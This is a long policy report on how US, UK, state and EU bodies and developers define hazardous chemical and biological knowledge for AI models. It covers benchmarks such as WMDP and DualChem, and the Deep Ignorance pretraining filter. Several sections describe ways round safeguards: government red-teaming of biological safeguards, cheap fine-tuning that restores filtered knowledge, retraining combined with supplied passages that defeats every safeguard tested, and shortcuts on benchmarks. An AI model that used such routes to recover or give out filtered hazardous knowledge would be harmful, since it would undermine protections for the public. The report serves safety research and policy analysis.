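In October 2024 the institute also published a request for information on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. The request covered chatbots and specialised systems, including tools that design proteins or predict how a molecule will behave. With the specialised tools, the hazard may be a new molecule or sequence that the model generates, which a list of dangerous documents would not contain. The institute asked researchers how they assess such models for dual-use abilities, which safeguards work, and what happens when someone combines several tools. Because the request was meant to collect opinions and not to set rules, it did not define hazardous knowledge.

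When Lutnick reorganised the institute in June 2025, NIST had not finalised the misuse guidance, and the request for information had not led to published guidance. Both documents are useful records of what federal specialists thought developers should consider, but neither became a settled public standard for checking a company's definition.

### Few results, and then none

The institute's early public results avoided the most sensitive biology. In late 2024 it reported on pre-deployment tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. For biology it used LAB-Bench, a public collection of questions on practical research tasks such as reading protocols and working with DNA sequences. A high score suggests that a model would be useful in a laboratory, but inferring danger from it requires a separate judgment about which laboratory skills matter for a weapon.

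The centre has since published assessments of Chinese models with public weights, which it can test without the developer's agreement because anyone can download them. NIST's website lists its April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a later assessment covered GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released in June. American companies hand over unreleased products with their safeguards removed and have commercial reasons to want confidentiality. The public is therefore least likely to see the results that bear most directly on these companies' restrictions.

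By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared. The centre also had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to establish the office in law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

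Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear officials could soften or suppress findings on subjects such as bioweapons to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Outsiders could judge these views more easily if the centre were still publishing, because they could see whether its findings changed.

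### State laws define the disaster

States have gone further than the federal government in writing CBRN risk into law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

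New York's legislature chose a different number in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as first passed | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the danger | "Catastrophic risk" | "Critical harm" | Follows California |
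| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | Follows California |
| Financial damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | Follows California |
| Link to CBRN weapons | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one | "Creation or use" of one | Follows California |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |

The casualty figures, such as 50 deaths, describe the outcome of an attack, which model tests cannot measure directly. A developer has to use a measurable proxy, such as a score on a virology test or the success of novices in a laboratory trial. California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess these thresholds, but does not specify what the thresholds should be.

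"Expert-level assistance" also differs from the wording in the Biden order. The Biden order's test was whether a model made weapons more accessible to people without training, while California's phrase describes the quality of the help, so a model could meet one standard and not the other. It might give specialist advice that a novice could not carry out, or basic guidance that is below expert level but gets a novice past the step where most people fail. The statute also does not specify which kind of expert sets the standard, which matters in biology, where much of the relevant skill is found in ordinary vaccine and virology laboratories.

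California also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose model. The exclusion covers a model's repetition of a textbook. It is harder to apply when a model gathers facts from 40 papers, corrects their errors and arranges them into a procedure, because every fact may be public although no one has published the procedure. Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb raised much the same problem in 1979. The developer has to decide first whether such an answer is excluded, and a court would consider the question only if the state brought a case.

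The law puts some pressure on that decision, because large developers must follow their published frameworks and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with this law. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could still raise its threshold, as Anthropic did for novel weapons, but it would have to explain the change publicly. It could withhold details to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets.

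New York's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court might eventually have decided how much biological help is too much. Amendments removed that ban. The amended Act relies on disclosure and incident reports, with a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) places the law in a wave of state legislation prompted by recent AI incidents. California then created a process for validating AI auditors in October 2026. An auditor can check whether a developer runs the biological tests it has described and applies the safeguards it has promised. The audit standard determines whether the auditor can also object that the tests cover the wrong biology, and a standard taken from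 the company's own framework leaves little room for that objection.

### A secret threshold for cyberattacks

The federal government has decided to set its own threshold in one field, the cyber capabilities of AI models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark, and models that reach the threshold become "covered frontier models". Participating developers are asked to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation, a research group, objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake when one official holds both roles. It proposes that federally funded research centres with cleared staff check the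 assessments.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the accompanying framework for developers in August and had still not released it a month later. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes covered models as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under that description, a model covered today could fall outside the boundary next year as the industry advances, although it would be just as useful to an attacker.

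The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so it sets no threshold for chemistry or biology. It does show that the government can define a level of danger itself while participation remains voluntary. Because the government does this in secret, a developer may learn that its model has crossed the threshold, but researchers and the public cannot discuss whether the threshold is set at the right level.

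### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These three areas are nearly the same as those in CAISSI's mission, and the Accord does not explain them. Neither list mentions nuclear or radiological weapons, but these could still be covered because both lists only give examples, introduced by "such as" in CAISSI's mission and "like" in the Accord.

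Each company committed to monitoring its models during training and deployment, having an internal team check that its controls work, bringing in an independent auditor or evaluator, and having an independent committee of its board oversee these measures. The auditor will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, an auditor could approve a biological filter that works as designed without checking whether the design covers the right hazards.

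The signatories also agreed to meet and establish standards. The companies could use those meetings to write a shared working definition themselves. Crowell & Moring says competitors that set standards together may face antitrust claims, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The Accord may still become partly enforceable. According to Arnold & Porter, a company that breaks a public promise could face a claim for deceptive practices, or action by the securities regulator if the promise misled investors. Government buyers and commercial customers could write the four layers into their contracts, and the Accord says that turning them into law may eventually make sense. But these routes would mostly enforce the controls a company has described. They would define hazardous biology only if the contract or law included a definition.

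The Associated Press reported that the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Part of that work has gone to the Super Intelligence Force, a new interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. After its first meeting, Clayton said the group had set out "a protocol and path" for making sure companies implement the Accord, as quoted in RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group also asked the president's council of science advisers to examine "biosecurity and dual-use applications". The force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and how the federal government should respond, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

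The group's charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would give the government evidence about what people try to extract from models, most of which companies now hold. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with wider rules on risk management and outside evaluation. In late November 2026, however, NIST still described CAISSI's agreements with developers as voluntary.

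### Six hundred questions about chemistry

CAISSI's most detailed known contribution to defining a chemical hazard is DualChem, a benchmark it developed with Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers and governments. Scale released the benchmark in October 2026. The two had been working together since February 2025 under a research agreement. Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry, a Scale executive said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

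DualChem has 600 questions with ambiguous purposes, whereas earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected them, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, gave the example of a question about synthesising a protein, where the same process could yield a useful material or a harmful one. The researchers also wanted to know how much uplift a model could give a novice.

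Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. They typically answered around half of the 600 questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. These scores measure competence in dual-use chemistry. A model that scores 67% is not necessarily more dangerous than one that scores 50%, because its extra correct answers might concern the least harmful questions.

The models' assessments of how severe each question's dual-use risk was differed significantly from those of experts. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Sehwag's team had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This may reflect poor judgement by the models, or it may reflect policy, since a developer can reasonably decide that its model should recognise a dual-use question and answer it anyway, as chemistry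 teachers do. Deciding which questions a model should have refused requires a view of how to weigh risk against benefit, and that view is part of the working definition.

The experts' severity ratings come close to such a definition for 600 cases. FedScoop's account does not make clear how much the centre's own specialists shaped the ratings. Scale also has ties to an AI developer, since Meta bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

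Scale has good reason to withhold the test data. Once questions circulate, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and a rising score no longer shows rising ability. Publishing the most severe questions might also point people towards dangerous procedures. But a chemist would need to see individual questions to learn where the experts drew the line between a useful synthesis and a worrying one. CAISI can use the test to report that one model gives more hazardous help than another, but the public can't learn from the scores which help the government considers hazardous.

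## The UK institute tests models and helps build a data filter

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), like CAISI, has no legal power over developers, so it cannot make them share a model, delay a release or remove material from their training data. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which makes it part of a ministry, not an independent regulator. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI receives unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

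### Access that developers can refuse

Testing by AISI is voluntary, and on 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the institute test it first. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI wrote in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Later that month, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico cited anonymous sources in reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a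 model.

AISI kept some access to new models. It tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release, and on 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI could publish its own definition of hazardous biology, but a developer that disliked it could ignore it or stop sending models. Refusing would also hurt the developer, because companies cite government testing as evidence that their models are safe. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding to keep its access, but its dependence on the companies limits how strongly it can push back when they disagree.

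The companies' ties to the British government now go beyond testing. In October the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will contribute mainly computing power, model credits and access to restricted models. The lab will work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. Its stated mission does not include deciding which biological knowledge a chatbot may share.

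### Testing models against chemists and biologists

In December 2025, AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overview of two years of testing. AISI measures models' scientific knowledge with two privately developed question sets, Chemistry QA and Biology QA, which cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. In May 2024, it had reported that leading models answered more than 600 private, expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training.

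Human experts averaged 48% on Chemistry QA and 38% on Biology QA. They had doctorates or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. AISI elsewhere reports that people with biology doctorates score 40% to 50%, so the 38% may reflect the inclusion of experts without doctorates. A model first beat the biology experts in 2024. By the end of 2025, leading models had far surpassed them, and the models' performance in chemistry was catching up fast.

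The human scores were probably low because the questions cover a wide range of topics, and a plant geneticist, for example, may know little about growing viruses. As with LAB-Bench, a high score does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. The comparison also depends on which experts are chosen, since someone who works on biosecurity policy may be a good judge of which knowledge is dangerous but still do badly on questions about laboratory technique.

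AISI also tested a skill closer to a weapon, viral recovery, which is recreating a virus from scratch. Non-experts with AI models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol than those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute tested this in a real laboratory, and its internal studies found that novices could do hard laboratory tasks with AI help. Because the experiment compared AI with the internet, it measured uplift much more directly than a quiz does. However, the ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a fivefold increase from 1% would be far less worrying than one from 15%.

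Vaccine researchers also recover viruses, so AISI made its own judgment about which dual-use biology to monitor when it singled out this skill. That judgment contributes to a public definition of hazard, but AISI has not made it a rule about what developers must remove or refuse.

AISI keeps its question sets private, as Scale AI does with DualChem, and it is more open about hacking than about biology. It lists posts from 2026 evaluating the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but none evaluating the biological or chemical capabilities of a named chatbot. Publishing such an evaluation might help an attacker choose a chatbot, but it would also let outside biologists judge whether AISI is concerned about the right risks.

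### Whose definition the safeguard tests used

AISI and CAISI have jointly tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. They found weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

Anthropic supplied the definition of harm used in the tests of its models. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the government testers detailed information about its content policy, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for evaluating answers, so that they would concentrate on the most valuable areas instead of searching blindly. A safeguard failed by Anthropic's standard if a tester got the model to answer a prohibited request. An answer to a permitted request would not count as a failure, even if AISI's biologists thought Anthropic should have prohibited it.

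The testers could use their own judgment in other parts of the work. Anthropic gave them versions of its models without safeguards, which they could use to measure capabilities with their own questions. The company credits both institutes with challenging its assumptions and identifying where its threat models, or descriptions of how someone might cause harm, needed more evidence. Such challenges could change what the company prohibits. Anthropic's account gives examples of technical repairs, but none of a category or prohibited request that changed because a government tester objected.

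AISI therefore uses its own idea of what is hazardous when it measures what a model can do, but it has used the developer's idea when testing whether safeguards work, at least at Anthropic.

### How the *Deep Ignorance* filter worked

AISI's researchers came closest to removing knowledge from a model in *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. Seven of its ten authors list AISI as an affiliation, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the work on the filter, and Stephen Casper of AISI led the attempts to break the finished models. The idea came from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI.

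The team took its examples of what to remove from WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge that Anthropic used in its own filtering experiment. WMDP also comes with a set of 24,453 biology papers for researchers who want to remove this knowledge from a trained model. O'Brien and his colleagues call the contents "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning information that is fairly harmless in itself but close to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

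They made the filter in two stages:

1. **The blocklist.** Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read 15,231 of the papers and extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass it judged whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if the proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained two or more of them.
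2. **The classifier.** A much smaller model, ModernBERT, could then review the flagged documents. The team had trained it on 198,184 examples. These included papers that the WMDP specialists had labelled, versions of papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, and web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier scored each document in chunks, and the filter removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the cut-off.

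A sample of the blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly", "bioinformatics" and the name of an HIV drug. These terms show that a document is about virology or medicine, but are weak evidence that it is dangerous. On a labelled test that included web pages, the blocklist flagged 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. Proxy documents made up about 36% of the test set. They are much rarer on the open web, so an even larger share of the documents flagged there would be harmless.

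The classifier's cut-off was 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter could remove a document that the classifier scored as very probably harmless. The team chose this value because it removed about 5% of the documents in the final phase of training. A cut-off of 0.5 removed only about 2%. The researchers accepted the loss of harmless text to avoid missing hazardous text. This is a defensible choice for an experiment, but a company building a commercial model might want a higher cut-off.

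### What the filtered models lost and kept

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first phase used 500 billion tokens from web pages, and the second used 50 billion tokens that included more scientific and instructional text. The strong filter used only the blocklist in both phases. It removed 8.42% of the documents (about 34.5 million) in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter was identical in the first phase, but in the second it used the classifier to keep some documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it removed 4.96%. Creating and running even the most computationally demanding version of the filter took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

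The researchers then gave the models two versions of the WMDP biology test. The first version listed four possible answers for the model to choose from. The second included only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability to. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, the broad academic exam, and averaged that score with the scores from three tests of common sense and reading.

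| Training data | Hazard test, answers shown | Hazard test, answers hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing yields 25% on the first three tests. The filtered models scored at about chance when the answer choices were hidden. When the choices were shown, the strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Some of the remaining 58% may come from skill at ruling out wrong answers.

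The general scores barely changed, and the researchers reported no apparent loss of abilities outside biology. They measured knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions, leaving out MMLU's virology and medical genetics sections because those overlap heavily with the hazard test. This was reasonable for an experiment on whether filtering can work at all, but the measure would not detect a loss of ordinary virology knowledge that a doctor might need.

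### How long the ignorance lasted

The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by training the filtered models on the WMDP papers. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those later safeguards.

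The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think this text could be the main obstacle, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce.

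If they are right, publishing an exact list of hazardous documents also shows attackers what to look for. WMDP releases its collection of papers only to researchers who apply for it, and *Deep Ignorance* did not release the documents that its filter removed.

The filter also failed when models were given a passage that contained the answer, as might happen if they could search the web. They then did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by disrupting a model's internal processing of hazardous text. No combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages. The paper points out that developers who keep their models on their own servers could use this weakness by giving trusted scientists a restricted library and everyone else the filtered model alone.

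The researchers acknowledge further limits to the study. Their models handle only text, were not trained to follow instructions as chatbots are, and are weaker than comparable public models. The tests measured factual knowledge, but making a weapon also takes planning and practical skill. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text.

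### The benchmark that supplied the hazard

*Deep Ignorance* took its definition of hazardous knowledge from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The team included researchers from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, SecureBio, universities such as MIT, and Scale AI, the company that later built DualChem with CAISI. They wrote more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but none on nuclear or radiological weapons. The biology part has 1,273 questions on six topics, most of them about viruses.

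The researchers wanted a test they could publish without helping anyone build a weapon. They divided knowledge into levels of hazard and wrote questions about the middle level, which is close to the most dangerous knowledge or forms a component of it. Specialists flagged questions they considered too sensitive, and the researchers removed these before release. One published question asks which type of virus can carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a student of gene therapy would need to know.

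Because of this screening, WMDP does not test the knowledge that worries specialists most. Researchers have to assume that a model that fails the middle-level questions also lacks the more dangerous knowledge. This is plausible, since advanced work usually builds on basics, but they cannot confirm it with the public test.

Some of the questions can also be answered using shortcuts. O'Brien and his colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part, and that three language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. The results in the table above come from versions of the test that correct for these shortcuts.

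Another problem is that WMDP shaped both the filter and the test. This is harder to correct, and it also affected Anthropic's experiment. *Deep Ignorance* drew its blocklist partly from papers used to write WMDP's questions.

### A research choice

In *Deep Ignorance*, WMDP's specialists chose the topics and papers, a language model from Meta selected the terms, and O'Brien's team set the rules and cut-offs. Neither Anthropic nor the British government decided what was hazardous. Government researchers took part, but *Deep Ignorance* describes no procedure by which AISI approved the list or asked virologists what knowledge they could do without.

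The authors acknowledge this gap. They write that a real product needs careful boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and that drawing them usually leaves grey areas which people can exploit. "We do not confront this challenge here," they write, and explain that they simply used WMDP as the target. They do not present the choice as British policy. The University of Oxford (2025) also announced the work as research by the three institutions, and quoted Casper as saying that filtering could help developers "balance safety and innovation".

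A developer that copied the filter could truthfully say that government researchers helped develop it. Customers might then think the government had approved the list of hazards, when it had only helped show that a filter built from someone else's list can work.

### Filtering by family of virus

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, a team of twelve with seven members from AISI, tried a kind of definition that outsiders can check more easily. They studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from words. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein.

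The researchers removed proteins according to the virus they came from. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.77% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data. A computer can apply such rules by looking up each virus in a public database, though people have to correct errors. The team added three hantaviruses by hand because they cause human disease but the database did not list humans as their hosts.

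The study's team identified a narrower group of "pathogens of concern" from American regulations on dangerous agents and from the export control list of the Australia Group, an informal association of countries. It used this group only to analyse the results, and did not train a model with only those pathogens removed from its data.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. The effect grew with model size, up to the largest model, which had three billion parameters. But the losses did not match what officials consider dangerous. In the largest model, most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions about mutations in influenza's family hardly changed. The researchers caution that they measured the models' abilities with viral proteins, and that there is no accepted way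 yet to translate such scores into a risk of harm.

Retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The expense of collecting text for retraining might protect a filtered chatbot, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases. AISI summarised the filter as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may have to be combined with controls on who can use the models or obtain the data for retraining them. Controlling the data would mean deciding which viral data to restrict for everyone, including scientists who never use an AI model.

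## The European Union makes CBRN a risk that must always be assessed

CAISI and AISI test models with developers' permission. The European Union's AI Act legally binds any company, including American and Chinese ones, that sells a general-purpose AI model in the Union, meaning a model that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect these models and fine their developers through its AI Office. The office could in principle tell a developer that the developer's definition of hazardous biology is too narrow, but it would need its own definition to do so, and the law contains only part of one.

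### From the Act to a voluntary code

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

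The Act mentions weapons in recital 110 rather than in Article 55. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Courts use them to interpret the law, but they create no duties by themselves. Recital 110 lists CBRN among the risks that international work on AI has identified, and mentions that a model might lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, turns these provisions into detailed commitments. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, describes the Code as the default way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission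 that it complies by other adequate means. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory does not comply.

The Code may also be temporary. Once Europe's standards bodies publish a harmonised standard for these duties, a developer that meets it will be legally presumed to comply. Following the Code does not create that presumption. The standards bodies could define CBRN risk more exactly or keep the present definition.

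### What the definition covers

Signatories of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must always assess four specified systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control over a model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code defines CBRN risks as those from enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents", including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or "significantly increasing the potential ...". Both criteria apply to the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of related weapons or materials.

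The Code does not define "malicious actors", a term broad enough to include a lone novice, a terrorist group with trained chemists, or a government. American definitions tend to specify a level of skill, but the European drafters avoided that choice by adding the second test. The two tests together cover a model that lowers a barrier by teaching a beginner to grow a virus and one that increases the impact by helping an experienced virologist make the virus more contagious.

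Accidents fit the definition less clearly. A laboratory might follow a model's bad advice and release a pathogen without anyone intending harm. That accident would still count under the definition's opening words, because the glossary treats any list introduced by "including" as a minimum.

The six activities cover nearly the whole path from an idea to an attack. The word "materials" extends the definition to pathogens and toxic chemicals that nobody has yet made into weapons. But vaccine researchers also design, acquire and distribute such materials. They differ from attackers in their intentions, which a classifier usually can't identify from a document or a question.

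The hardest word to interpret is "significantly", because the Code gives no number or baseline for it. Even AISI's finding that AI made novices almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus would not settle whether the effect is significant, because a developer could argue that most novices would still fail. The developer might also compare its model with rival models and conclude that releasing one more adds very little. The Code's only guidance on such doubts is to interpret the list of risks in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm.

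The definition concerns what a model enables people to do. It names no specific pathogen, chemical, document or question, so an engineer could not build a data filter from it. It is a general category, though it is described more fully than most.

### How a model passes through the Code

Suppose a signatory has trained a chatbot that is unusually good at virology and wants to sell it in Europe. The signatory must assess the CBRN risk even if it thinks the model is harmless, because the drafters decided that every signatory must do so. It must also look for systemic risks beyond the four listed.

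The company then writes scenarios, which describe how the harm might come about. It chooses their number and level of detail, but both must be "appropriate". The requirement applies to each identified risk, and CBRN counts as a single risk, so the text does not expressly require separate scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. A company that wrote three scenarios about viruses and none about nerve agents would probably fall short, but the AI Office would have to argue this from the word "appropriate".

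Next, the company chooses its tests, which must be at least state of the art, include open-ended probing, and use the best available techniques for drawing out what the model can do. The evaluators need technical skill and knowledge of the field, typically shown by a relevant doctorate or three years' work experience. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as studies of how much a model helps human participants, and stand-in tests where the material is classified, which would suit testing on nuclear weapons. They don't name a benchmark or set of questions. After testing, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm, which it may express as a word such as "moderate".

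Whether a model can be sold depends on acceptance criteria that the company writes itself. For each specified risk, the company must divide models' abilities into measurable tiers, at least one of which its own model has not reached. It must also justify why the risk is acceptable under these tiers, and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the model fails the criteria, the company may not sell it until further safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The Code therefore requires companies to hold back dangerous models, but lets each company define in its own safety framework when a model is too dangerous. The company must show the AI Office the unredacted framework and explain every later change.

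The company also chooses the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give examples, including filtering training data, conversation filters, refusal training and limiting access to vetted users. Their example of data filtering concerns text that might teach a model to misrepresent its own reasoning, not text about pathogens. The company could therefore leave every virology paper in the training data and still follow the Code, if its other safeguards were good enough.

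Those safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model, to a degree that suits how the company releases it. Refusals offer little protection when a model's weights are public, so the requirement might push developers of such models to filter the training data, although the text does not require it. The Code's opening principles encourage methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but nobody has specified how much lost biomedical ability would be undue.

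Independent outside evaluators normally test the model before release too. The company chooses them, but they must not depend on it financially and must have expertise in the risk in question. They can use their own test questions, and so apply their own idea of what counts as hazardous biology. The company must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company doesn't have to follow their conclusions, but it must report whether and how their findings influenced its decision.

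A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is that it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account. The second is that the new model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. The reference can be a model that was already on the market when the Code appeared. Such models never had to pass the Code's full assessment, but the company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

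Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day the model goes on sale. The report includes the test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, a description of the safeguards, and a list of topics the model should refuse to discuss. That list might be the closest the AI Office gets to the company's working definition of hazardous knowledge. It reveals more of that definition if the company describes the laboratory techniques it has in mind than if it only writes "biological weapons".

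Signatories may remove from the report only what national security law requires them to withhold. An American developer with classified results from testing its model for nuclear risk would presumably have to withhold them from the AI Office. The office could then see that the developer had run the tests, but not the results.

The Code does not include a step where the office approves the model. The office can object once it has the report, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce its objections with fines. The public sees at most a summary. The company must publish one only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive details.

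### Who drafted it, and what the companies wanted

The AI Office appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, among them Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern AI research, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The office selected the experts for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025).

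CBRN was on the list of risks from the first draft, in November 2024, to the final text. In the first draft it meant dual-use science that could enable attacks with such weapons. The final version also covers accidents and materials, though the word "significantly" narrows its scope. The first draft listed six risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the present four were compulsory. Discrimination became one of many examples that developers draw on when they look for further risks, which angered civil rights groups.

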